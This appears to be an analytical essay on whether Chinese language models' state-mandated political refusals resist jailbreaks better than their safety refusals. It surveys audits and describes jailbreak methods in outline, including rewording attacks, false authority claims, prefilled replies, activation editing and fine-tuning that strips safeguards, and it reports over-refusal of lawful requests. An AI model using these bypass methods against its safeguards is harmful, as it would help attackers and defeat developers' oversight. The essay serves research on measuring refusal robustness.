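# Why state-mandated refusals in language models can prove more robust than harm-prevention refusals

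## The two kinds of refusal and what robustness means

Large language models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek refuse requests for two different reasons. The Chinese state requires developers to restrict certain political subjects. The developers also train their models, as companies elsewhere do, to withhold help with weapons, cyberattacks and other harms. Carefully worded prompts often get past the refusals meant to prevent harm, and many people believe the political refusals are harder to get past.

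That belief took shape in early 2025 around R1, a model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working before it answers. It is also open-weight, so anyone can run or alter it using the trained parameters DeepSeek published. In *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, an audit for the testing company Promptfoo, Webster gave the model 1,360 prompts on subjects such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping. R1 refused about 85% of them. Around the same time, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 on an automated attack on R1, using 50 prompts drawn at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests. R1 blocked none of the 50.

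Press coverage soon presented the two behaviours together. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, reported the Cisco result and, a few lines later, that R1 changed the subject when asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989. Readers probably concluded that DeepSeek could make a refusal robust when the government cared about it.

But Webster's 85% comes from questions put plainly, while Cisco's zero comes from software that searches for a wording that gets through, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. Webster also ran attacks and concluded that the political censorship was "brittle" and trivial to bypass. He gives examples but no success rate, so this finding is weaker than Cisco's. Even Dyos noted that a lightly altered question about Tiananmen got an accurate answer. The early evidence therefore showed that the model refused many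 political questions when asked directly and that its safety refusals collapsed under attack, but not that its political refusals would have survived the same attack.

R1 was not the only model to do badly. Futurism reported that in the same Cisco test, Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model, failed 96% of the time, though OpenAI's o1-preview failed only 26% of the time. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods might have weakened R1's safety, and Webster speculated that DeepSeek had done the bare minimum to satisfy the censors. Neither Cisco nor Webster tested these guesses. Both guesses amount to low effort, which is a little awkward for the common belief. DeepSeek's safety refusals have not obviously improved since. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, reported attack success rates of 98–100% against the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

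### Political and safety refusals

A political refusal is a model's refusal to discuss or help with something because a state requires the model's developer to restrict it. In one prompt, Webster asked R1 how to get round media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. R1 gave no help and replied that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

In a safety refusal, a model declines a request because helping could cause harm. The standard example is a model answering a request for bomb-making instructions with "Sorry, I can't help with that". *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) also uses this example.

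The definitions depend on the reason for a refusal, and reasons can overlap. China's rules mandate both harm prevention and silence about the country's history, so a Chinese model that won't explain explosives may be both complying with a regulator and preventing an injury. It makes sense to count that as a safety refusal, since the request would be dangerous regardless of any government's view. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), however, defines censorship as refusal with a political or institutional side, which keeps a model's output in line with laws and policies. Read literally, that definition covers much ordinary harm prevention.

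A request can be both political and harmful. Most developers would want a model to refuse to help rig an election, even if no state required it. The political scientist Andrew Hall built *The Dictatorship Eval* from such requests to test whether models would assist a would-be autocrat. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted 96 of its prompts, in categories ranging from election manipulation to ethnic persecution, and used a separate set of 144 similar prompts for their attack tests. A refusal to help plan a coup is weak evidence of obedience to a censor, so attack results from these prompts bear on political refusals less directly than the word "political" suggests.

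Researchers usually have to infer why a model withheld help, because the true reason is rarely stated in the reply. They can do this most cleanly by changing one politically relevant detail of the request and keeping everything else the same. Liu and colleagues asked Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to help organise a lawful petition. When the request named Canadian cities, Kimi produced a practical plan. When it named Chinese cities, Kimi pointed the user to official channels instead, which is a deflection: a reply that withholds help without openly refusing. General caution about petitions can't explain the difference.

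Even this inference has limits, because American models in the same experiment also refused more often when a request concerned China, though the effect was much smaller. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* asked ten commercial models to write material critical of governments around the world. They refused 34% of the requests about restrictive states and 14% of those about permissive ones. So some refusals that look like obedience to a state probably have another cause. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, treat government censorship as a source of bias in its own right. That seems correct for the Chinese models as a group, but the cause of any single refusal remains uncertain.

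### How a refusal gets into a model

A language model is first trained to predict what comes next in a large body of text (14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for the model underneath R1). Developers can't realistically remove every objectionable passage from that much text, so the model learns facts about both Tiananmen and chemistry at this stage, but it mostly lacks a settled habit of refusing requests.

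The habit of refusing comes from post-training, the stage in which developers shape how the model behaves. They usually begin by training it on example requests paired with the replies they want. If the examples pair dangerous requests with polite refusals, the model learns to refuse politely. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

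For questions with no checkable answer, the score comes from a reward model, a second model that grades replies. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one built for safety. Staff assembled 106,000 prompts with replies labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines, and trained the reward model to tell the two apart. A separate reward model graded helpfulness. During reinforcement learning, R1 wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and training made replies more likely if they scored above the average for that group and less likely if they scored below it. If three of the 16 replies to a question about nerve agents were refusals, and the safety reward model scored them above the average, R1 would then refuse such questions slightly more often.

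This process works the same way whether a guideline comes from a safety team or a ministry, so a developer could use it to install political refusals by changing the labels. It is harder to say whether DeepSeek did so. Webster noticed that R1's political refusals came without the written reasoning that normally precedes its answers, and he used the missing reasoning to count them. These refusals look like a stock response that the model learned by rote, but they could also come from software at the company hosting the copy he queried, since he reached R1 through an intermediary.

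Such software is a service filter, a program around the model that blocks prompts or replies and is separate from anything the model has learned. DeepSeek's own filter first checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If something matches, it sends the exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven written standards, and withdraws the reply if V3 finds a breach. One standard forbids advice on making weapons and another requires replies to comply with local policies, laws and regulations, so a single filter can enforce both kinds of restriction.

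It can also make a weak model look strong. DeepSeek combined its own safety questions with a collection of 2,232 attack templates and recorded how often R1 gave an unsafe reply:

| | Asked plainly | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the service filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

With the filter on, attacked prompts produced fewer unsafe replies than plain ones because the system rejected 87% of the attacked prompts outright, not because the model had become more resistant. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter, so the results in the top row apply.

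The same confusion arises with political topics. Ablove and colleagues intercepted the traffic between five Chinese chat services and a browser. When they asked Alibaba's model, Qwen, "Who is the leader of China?", it named Xi Jinping in an ordinary, accurate reply, which the service then hid behind a content warning. A user would have seen what looked like a political refusal, even though the model had answered. In a related case, Fortune (2025) found that a small version of R1 running on a laptop answered questions about Tiananmen that the online version would not. The laptop version had no service filter, but it was also a different model, made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

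### Four meanings of "robust"

People call a refusal robust when they mean at least four different things.

In the loosest sense, a model's refusals are robust if it often refuses when asked plainly. The direct refusal rate measures this as the share of requests a model refuses when users don't try to get around its refusals. Webster's 85% is an example. A censor who worries mainly about ordinary users might care about little besides this rate.

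Security researchers usually call a refusal robust if it holds when the request is reworded. They test this by trying other phrasings of requests that a model has refused, generally with a program. Liu and colleagues' program combines disguises from a fixed library and makes at most 64 attempts per request, while another model judges whether each reply fulfills the original request. A success proves that someone can get past the refusal, but if every attempt fails, a more persistent attacker might still succeed.

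A refusal may also be robust to activation editing, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, or its weights to the same effect, to alter one behaviour. The editor finds a pattern in the signals that goes with refusing and weakens it, so the wording of the request hardly matters. *Refusal Steering* (2025) did this to Chinese models and reduced their political refusals while keeping 99% of their safety performance on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. An editor can therefore remove much of one kind of refusal and leave the other nearly intact, but this doesn't show which kind is harder to remove, because the method was designed to spare the safety refusals.

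Finally, anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can train it further, so robustness also depends on how much of a refusal remains afterwards. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper warns that others could undo the model's protections this way. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* cites earlier experiments in which even training on harmless data weakened safety behaviour.

A model that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another. For example, it might refuse nearly every question about Tiananmen but answer once the wording changes, or it might refuse every rewording but stop refusing after a single edit to its weights. The tests also assume attackers with different access. Anyone with a chat window can reword a question, but editing and retraining require the weights, so they are rarely a threat to a model that its developer keeps private.

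### Measuring what survives an attack

For rewording, the most useful number is the recovery rate, which is the share of initially refused requests that a model answers after an attack. It appears in papers as the conditional attack success rate.

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{requests refused and then recovered}}{\text{requests refused}}$$

It must be reported alongside the direct refusal rate, as a hypothetical example shows. Researchers send two models the same 100 requests, then use the same attack on the requests each model refused.

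| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when asked plainly | 90 | 40 |
| Recovered by the attack | 63 | 8 |
| Recovery rate | 70% | 20% |
| Still refused | 27 | 32 |

Model B withholds more after the attack, although Model A would look far stricter in an audit that used only plain questions. The share that stays refused is the direct refusal rate times one minus the recovery rate, which is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for Model A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for Model B. The order could easily have been reversed. If the attack had recovered 57 of Model A's refusals instead of 63, Model A would have kept 33 and withheld more than Model B, despite its much worse recovery rate.

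Cisco reported a slightly different measure, the share of all 50 prompts on which its attack succeeded. The 100% result implies that the attack could bypass every safety refusal R1 would have made on those prompts. But we can't tell from it how many prompts R1 would have refused when asked plainly, which might have been all 50 or only five.

Recovery rates should be compared carefully when the two sets of refusals differ. Model A's 90 refusals presumably include borderline requests that Model B answered, and those may be the easiest to recover. Comparisons of political and safety refusals have the same problem, because the requests can't be identical. They should at least use the same attack and the same number of attempts.

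Measuring robustness also requires deciding what counts as an answer. This is fairly clear for a request for bomb-making instructions, since the reply either contains usable instructions or doesn't. But a model may respond to a political question with a state-aligned answer, which gives the government's account. A judge who only checks whether the model replied will record this as a recovery, even though the user has learned nothing the state wanted to withhold.

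## What the models refuse when asked directly

Plain questions show which requests a model refuses before anyone attacks it, and whether it refuses politics more readily than weapons or malware.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu drew 145 questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Thirty cover less sensitive subjects, which people in China can look up on a domestic search engine. Pan and Xu put the questions to four models from China and five from the United States, in up to 100 separate conversations per model, and shuffled the order each time.

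| Model | Year | Refused when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023–2025 | 0–2.8% |

Every Chinese model refused more often than every American one, but the Chinese models also differed from each other, with BaiChuan refusing six times as often as ChatGLM. The eight models other than Ernie Bot were also asked the questions in English. They generally refused less in English, though language made much less difference than the model's country of origin.

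DeepSeek's 36% is far below the 85% that Webster measured on R1. The 30 milder questions can't explain most of the gap. Even if DeepSeek had answered all of them, it would have refused only about 45% of the remaining 115. The rest of the difference probably comes from what the prompts asked for. Many of Pan and Xu's questions are factual, such as who the journalist Gao Yu is, while Webster's included requests for help with activism. A direct refusal rate depends on the questions as well as the model, so rates from different lists aren't comparable.

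Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was under 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human judgment more than 90% of the time, but it would miss long evasions, so they also checked for completely inaccurate replies. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Some of these errors must come from ordinary gaps in knowledge, since the American models made them too. Still, refusals and errors together left DeepSeek's users without a correct answer roughly half the time or more.

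Pan and Xu suspect that regulation explains much of the gap between the two groups, and they tested some other explanations. The two groups behaved much more alike on the 30 less sensitive questions, where the Chinese models should also have done badly if they were simply less capable. The Chinese models did only somewhat better in English than in Chinese, but they should have done far better if the problem were that China's censored internet lacks text about suppressed events.

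I don't think the first of these tests rules out as much as it seems to.

The Chinese internet has little material on sensitive subjects, so a model trained on it would do worse on those than on mild ones. Pan and Xu counted "I don't know" as a refusal, so some of the refusals may reflect missing knowledge. The version of ChatGLM they used came out before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and it refused the least of the four models. This hints that regulation increased refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness equally well. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

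### Political requests beside other harmful requests

None of those 145 questions is a request for anything dangerous, so they can't show whether Chinese models refuse political requests more strictly than harmful ones. Liu and colleagues compared the two directly. They matched 58 of their political requests, such as requests for help rigging an election or persecuting a minority, with 58 non-political requests of similar severity from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. The non-political requests came from a pool covering hacking, harassment, illegal goods, copyright, and chemical and biological harms. The researchers tested four American and four Chinese models on all 116 requests in English.

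| Model | Political requests refused | Non-political requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7% | 84.2% |
| **American models** | **64.7%** | **94.3%** |
| Doubao | 96.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 100% |
| **Chinese models** | **88.8%** | **100%** |

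On plain requests, each Chinese model refused every harmful non-political request but refused political requests less often. DeepSeek can recognise harmful requests, so the weakness in its safety refusals must have another cause.

Liu and colleagues were asking something narrower, which was whether the gap between Chinese and American models is larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. It is, by 18.4 percentage points:

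$$(88.8 - 64.7) - (100.0 - 94.3) = 24.1 - 5.7 = 18.4$$

This result is fragile. The eight models can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and about a quarter of those splits produce a difference at least this large (p = 0.243). Dropping GPT-4o from the American group lowers the difference to 16.8 points, and dropping Gemini as well lowers it to −0.9. Most of the apparent difference therefore comes from Gemini, which refused only a fifth of the political requests. GPT-5.5 refused more of them than either DeepSeek or Qwen did.

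The score also has a ceiling problem. The American models already refused 94.3% of the non-political requests, so the Chinese models could lead by at most 5.7 points there. By the same formula, a Chinese model that refused everything would score 35.3 − 5.7 = 29.6 points and look even more politically selective than the real ones. A positive score could therefore reflect either political targeting or general caution, and testing more models wouldn't fix this.

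### Changing only the country

The experiment that included Kimi's Canadian and Chinese petitions is more informative. Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests in which an ordinary citizen asks for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. The requests concern 18 policies, and each comes in three versions that differ only in the names of the cities and the government. For example, a minimum-wage request mentions Guangzhou and Wuhan in one version, Lyon and Marseille in another, and the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale in the third.

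| | Refused, set in China | Refused, set in a foreign democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% |
| **Chinese models** | **86.1%** | **24.0%** |
| **American models** | **22.9%** | **0.0%** |

The Chinese models refused 28.5% of prompts about the invented towns, close to their rate for real foreign cities. So naming a place sets off the refusals only when the place is in China. All four models show the effect, and it is so large that the small number of models hardly matters. AI reviewers classified most of the replies, but the effect held up when human coders checked a sample, finding refusal rates of 77.3% for China and 21.6% for foreign countries.

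ByteDance's Doubao is unusual in refusing most of the foreign requests too. It seems to refuse to help with political activism in general, and more often when the activism is in China. DeepSeek and Kimi are much closer to the usual idea of a state-mandated refusal, since they help with nearly nine in ten foreign requests and refuse nearly all the Chinese ones.

The American models refused 22.9% of requests about China and none of the foreign versions, even though no Chinese regulator directs their developers, so regulation may not explain all of the Chinese models' 62-point gap. The American models may have learned an association between Chinese activism and danger from their training text, or their refusals may be meant to protect users who could face arrest. If the same cause operates equally in the Chinese models, it would account for a little over a third of their gap. The rest seems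 specific to Chinese development, although the experiment can't show whether regulation produced it.

Liu and colleagues queried the models through their providers and counted blocks by the providers' own content review as refusals. Some of the refusals in the 86.1% figure may therefore have come from those filters rather than from the models.

### Opinions and organising

In research on Chinese social media published in 2013, King, Pan and Roberts found that censors left a lot of harsh criticism of the government online and concentrated on posts that could help people act together. Officials have more to fear from crowds than from complaints, which can help them learn what is going wrong.

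Liu and colleagues built this distinction into their 216 requests. Half ask for help with organising other people, for instance in a strike or a petition drive. The other half ask for help with something a person does alone, such as writing an opinion piece. Within each half, some requests support the government's policy and some oppose it. The Chinese models refused the following shares:

| | Expressing an opinion | Organising people |
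|---|---|---|
| Supporting the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposing the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |
| **Both** | **32.6%** | **59.7%** |

The models refused to organise a rally *for* the government more often than they refused to write an article against it. This fits the pattern on social media quite well, but a developer who only wanted to suppress dissent would have no reason to build such a model. These rates average over all three settings, so the rates for China alone are probably much higher.

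The effect also varied widely between models. Asking for help with organising raised the refusal rate by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but made no difference for DeepSeek (−2 points). DeepSeek refused almost anything political about China, whether or not it involved other people. As a check, Liu and colleagues included requests to organise harmless events such as a charity book drive, where the effect was only 8 points. The effect was about 19 points larger for political organising, but this difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for having only four models (p = 0.26). The evidence for a China effect is much stronger than the evidence that Chinese models in general are especially likely to refuse help with organising.

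The models also refused 41.7% of the requests to express opposition alone, which is more than the social media pattern would predict. To test whether this was because the models couldn't distinguish criticism from organising, Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models, in Chinese, to label the same requests instead of carrying them out. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi labelled 95.2% of the solitary criticism as non-mobilising and 99.8% of the organising requests as mobilising.

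Yet these three models had refused 20.6% of the requests that they themselves labelled as non-mobilising. The share was 35.1% for DeepSeek, 17.6% for Qwen and 7.9% for Kimi. The comparison is imperfect because the labels come from Chinese prompts and the refusals from English ones, but it makes it unlikely that the models refused these requests because they couldn't tell them apart from mobilising ones.

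Doubao, by contrast, refused even to label a request about organising people in China in 61 of 72 attempts, although it labelled all of the charity events. The topic alone seems to trigger the refusal, whatever the task. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it also refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make their models refuse too much because allowing a forbidden answer has worse consequences for them than blocking a permitted one. Training against other harms may also have made the models more likely to refuse anything that looks sensitive, or the models may have learned to refuse from state media in their training text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The breadth of the refusals still matters for any later attack test, because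 if a model refuses many harmless requests, an attack may easily overcome those refusals.

### Replies that withhold without refusing

So far the numbers are mostly counts of refusals. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of naming China shrank from 62 points to about 18. Taken at face value, this would mean the models discriminate much less in Chinese.

A large part of the explanation is that the models often deflect in Chinese instead of refusing openly. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. When Liu and colleagues counted deflections as unhelpful too, the effect of naming China in the Chinese-language test rose to about 32 points. That is still only half the English effect, so deflection doesn't explain everything. But an auditor who counted only open refusals would have missed much of the restriction,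 mainly in the language most people in China use.

State-aligned answers are a bigger problem because they can look like full cooperation. To measure them, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asks a model political questions and calculates the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agree with. In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, matching the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, and 7% in English. CAISI called it "highly censored" in Chinese and "relatively uncensored" in English.

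That verdict applies to talking points, not to refusals. Kimi K2.6, a later version, refused 84.7% of the English requests for help with political activity in China. The two versions may differ, but the tasks also differ, and a model can describe Chinese politics fairly in English while still declining to help anyone take part in it.

The same distinction helps explain some results from October 2026 that otherwise look contradictory. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese and foreign models for the testing company Vals AI. The Chinese models differed widely. DeepSeek's latest model refused often, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed the government's position instead. Some were openly critical, such as GLM-5.3 Flash, which began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human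 rights.

In the same month, the company Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. According to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, another language model judged 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions (86.7%) to be censored. Interpretic was releasing its own uncensored version of Qwen, so it had an interest in a high number, and nobody outside the company had reproduced the result by early November. Qwen could still be heavily censored and rarely refuse, if most of its censored answers gave the official account. Liu and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3.8 Max refused 70.8% of requests for help with activity in China. A model can answer a factual question with the official account, but no official account would help a user organise a petition, so the model has to refuse or deflect.

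Scoring a refusal is then partly a matter of choice. Ozerov placed answers on a scale from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), and readers of his charts can choose whether to count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or leave it out. A model that refused every question would score as perfectly neutral under the first rule and as pro-China as possible under the second. Neither result seems right, and it's probably better to report refusals, deflections and state-aligned answers separately.

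A benchmark from the German company Aleph Alpha comes closer to this, testing models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the models gave balanced answers in only 17–41% of cases. In the rest they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

State-aligned answers also seem to have a different trigger from refusals. The think tank CEIAS asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition movements and minorities in other countries. In CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, Kimi switched to Party messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whichever country the question concerned. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the country mattered a great deal. Perhaps a sensitive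 topic is enough to bring out Party messaging, while an open refusal usually requires a connection to China. But the contrast might instead come from the difference in task, because CEIAS asked the models questions while Liu and colleagues asked them for help with political activity.

### The language of the question

In most of the larger tests, Chinese models were more restrictive in Chinese. CEIAS found that significant Party framing appeared in 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin, and Ozerov found more pro-China answers in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. Answers differed slightly even between Simplified Chinese, used on the mainland, and Traditional Chinese, used mainly in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

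Some smaller tests produced conflicting results. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen with just over 100 prompts, in which answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. In China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, Qwen's English answer followed the leadership's priorities more closely than its Chinese or Danish answers did. But that test used a single question, so it mostly shows that the rule has exceptions.

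The language effect may arise partly because models use the language to infer who is asking. Ozerov tested this by telling models which country the company using them was in. Some gave answers more favourable to China when told the company was in mainland China than when told it was in the United States. If this explanation is right, part of what looks like a fixed restriction depends on cues that any user can change without an attack in the usual sense.

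### Outside China

If state pressure produces political refusals, they should show up in other countries where the state controls information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison. It uses replies from 14 models to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, including politicians, activists and diplomats. The replies are in the six official UN languages, where the models supported them.

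Refusals were rare, at 3.3% of more than 156,000 replies. But two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, especially about people born in Russia. When someone asked YandexGPT in Russian about Hunter Biden, the American president's son, it replied that there were many websites on the topic and offered a search link. DeepSeek and Qwen similarly refused more questions about Chinese figures than about people from elsewhere, so the focus on domestic politics isn't unique to China.

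Models from countries that aren't authoritarian can also refuse most often on domestic subjects. With its safety filters at their default setting, Google's Gemini refused questions most often when they were about people from the United States and other developed countries. Google presumably had its own reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment over elections. Even if no official has asked it to, a company may avoid politics at home because mistakes there would hurt it most. A domestic focus is therefore consistent with state pressure but isn't good evidence for it on its own.

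Noels and colleagues separated refusals that a model seemed to have written itself from canned ones, which repeated the same text for clearly different questions. GigaChat and YandexGPT produced many canned refusals, which suggests that a service filter replaced the model's reply. These Russian models are the most striking case outside China, but their refusals may show little about what the models themselves have learned. Some of the other refusals were probably honest admissions of ignorance, because the study also counted a model as refusing when it said it didn't know a person.

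Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures, but it often left out things that other models mentioned, which a count of refusals would miss. Noels and colleagues looked for accusations or praise that at least 80% of the models included, then checked which models omitted them. The method is reasonable, but its finding about Wenxiaoyan is suggestive at best. For accusations and praise concerning crimes, the models reached that level of agreement on only 9 of 57 figures born in China. Most of the models were also Western, so a Chinese model could look evasive simply because it had learned from different sources.

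### What a first reply leaves open

Most of these tests measure only a model's first reply to one fixed wording. Some changes to the setting weaken refusals even when nobody is trying to get around them. Ozerov found that Chinese models typically refused less when he ran them inside software built for coding agents. Pan and Xu warn that describing the dissident Ai Weiwei as an artist rather than a pro-democracy activist might change whether a model answers.

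Someone who wants an answer can deliberately vary such details and keep trying. In Liu and colleagues' attack tests, the models that refused most political requests were not the hardest to get past. The Chinese models' perfect record on non-political harmful requests also comes from undisguised requests.

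## How the two kinds of refusal hold up under rewording

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests involving cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every request when it was worded plainly. FAR.AI then tried three jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to get past a model's refusals, and found that rewording could get the model to answer nearly all the requests.

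| Attack | Requests answered | Attacker's time | What the attacker had to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak already public | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
| A false claim of authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The user's message and the system message |
| A reply begun in advance | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Both messages and the start of the model's reply |

A system message is a set of standing instructions that an app's developer gives a model before the user writes anything. Success rates ranged from 98% to 100% across the domains. Since the model had refused everything at first, these are also its recovery rates.

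The 15-minute jailbreak is the most revealing because someone wrote it for an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media, and it still worked unchanged on V4-Pro. Blocking an attack that is already public is one of the easiest ways for a developer to improve robustness. *Security Stress Test* concludes that if DeepSeek updated its safeguards between the two models, the updates failed to address this attack. The jailbroken model also did nearly as well as usual on biology, chemistry and coding tasks, so the jailbreak didn't make its answers useless to attackers.

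### Political requests under automated attack

If political refusals are much more robust than this, an attack should get models to answer far fewer of the political requests they had refused. Liu and colleagues ran such an attack on eight models in English, Chinese and French, using their 144 requests for help with authoritarian politics. Their program tried up to 64 disguises for each refused request. A judging model scored every reply from 1 to 10, with only a 10 counting as a success, and the program favoured disguises that had raised the score.

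The recovery rates, ordered from highest to lowest in English, were as follows:

| Model | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (China) | 87.5% | 57.6% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o (US) | 81.4% | 91.1% | 73.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 (China) | 73.6% | 84.4% | 77.1% |
| Doubao (China) | 69.4% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Max (China) | 67.6% | 38.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 63.6% | 60.4% | 70.7% |
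| Gemini 3.5 Flash (US) | 15.6% | 38.0% | 34.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (US) | 8.3% | 31.9% | 17.6% |
| **Chinese models** | **74.5%** | **65.9%** | **60.2%** |
| **American models** | **40.7%** | **52.1%** | **48.0%** |

In English, about three quarters of the Chinese models' refusals failed under rewording. DeepSeek's refusals were the weakest of all eight models. The American average of 40.7% is misleading because no American model was close to it. GPT-4o did worse than three of the four Chinese models and GPT-5.5 did only slightly better than Qwen, while Claude and Gemini kept most of their refusals.

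Liu and colleagues found almost no relationship between how often a model refused plain requests and how well its refusals held up under attack. Only Claude and Gemini were both strict and robust. With so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, but some individual models differed sharply. Doubao and Claude both refused most political requests in the earlier comparison without attacks (96.6% and 87.9%), yet the attack overcame 69.4% of Doubao's refusals in English and 8.3% of Claude's.

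Gemini's result is stranger, because it refused only 20.7% of the political requests in the earlier comparison. The attack test used different requests and a different measure of strictness, the share of requests that the judge did not score as fulfilled, so hedged or partial answers could make a model look strict. If many of Gemini's first replies were hedged or partial, its low recovery rate partly means that rewording didn't turn them into full answers. That is a less impressive kind of robustness than Claude's seems to be, though some of Claude's replies may have been hedged or partial too.

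Liu and colleagues conclude that weakness under rewording is "a general property of model alignment" and has little to do with political content. There's a good case for this. No government requires OpenAI to make GPT-4o refuse requests about rigging elections, yet its refusals failed about as often as the Chinese models' did. The same post-training methods can install both kinds of refusal, and a model that learns to refuse certain wordings will probably be vulnerable to others, whatever the subject. FAR.AI's results fit too, since DeepSeek's safety refusals also looked perfect until someone attacked them. If Liu and colleagues are right, a state's demand may make a model refuse more often without making its refusals harder to bypass.

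The conclusion goes a little further than the experiment. All 144 requests were political, so the test compares only companies and can't rule out that a single model's refusals hold up better on some subjects than on others. Claude's 8.3% also shows that the weakness isn't inevitable. Liu and colleagues call their attack results preliminary, and human coders have checked a sample of the plain refusals but not of the attack results.

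A refusal that fails under attack may still do what a censor wants. Liu and colleagues borrow the idea of friction from the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who has argued that Chinese internet censorship works largely by making information inconvenient to reach. Most people give up, though a determined person can get through. Few users will try 64 versions of a question. But the belief that political refusals are harder to get past is about determined users, so friction doesn't support it.

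### DeepSeek in three languages

Switching from English to Chinese lowered the recovery rate for political refusals by about 30 points for DeepSeek and 29 for Qwen, as one might expect if Chinese companies protect these refusals best in Chinese. But it raised the rate by 14 points for Doubao and 11 for Kimi, a difference hidden by the average drop of about 9 points.

The French results make the home-language explanation harder to believe even for DeepSeek. Its refusals were much more robust in French (26.6% recovered) than in Chinese (57.6%), and there is no obvious political reason for DeepSeek to refuse authoritarian requests most robustly in French. Perhaps the disguises worked badly in French, or perhaps its French answers were less complete and the judge scored them below 10. DeepSeek's recovery rate varies by 61 points with the language of the test, so any claim about the robustness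 of its political refusals is unreliable if it rests on one language.

### Comparing the two attack results

DeepSeek's recovery rate was 87.5% on political requests and 98–100% on weapons and cyberattacks, so the gap that people expect is there, at roughly 10 to 13 points. Using the 74.5% average for political requests makes the gap look larger, because that figure covers four companies and FAR.AI tested only one of them, DeepSeek.

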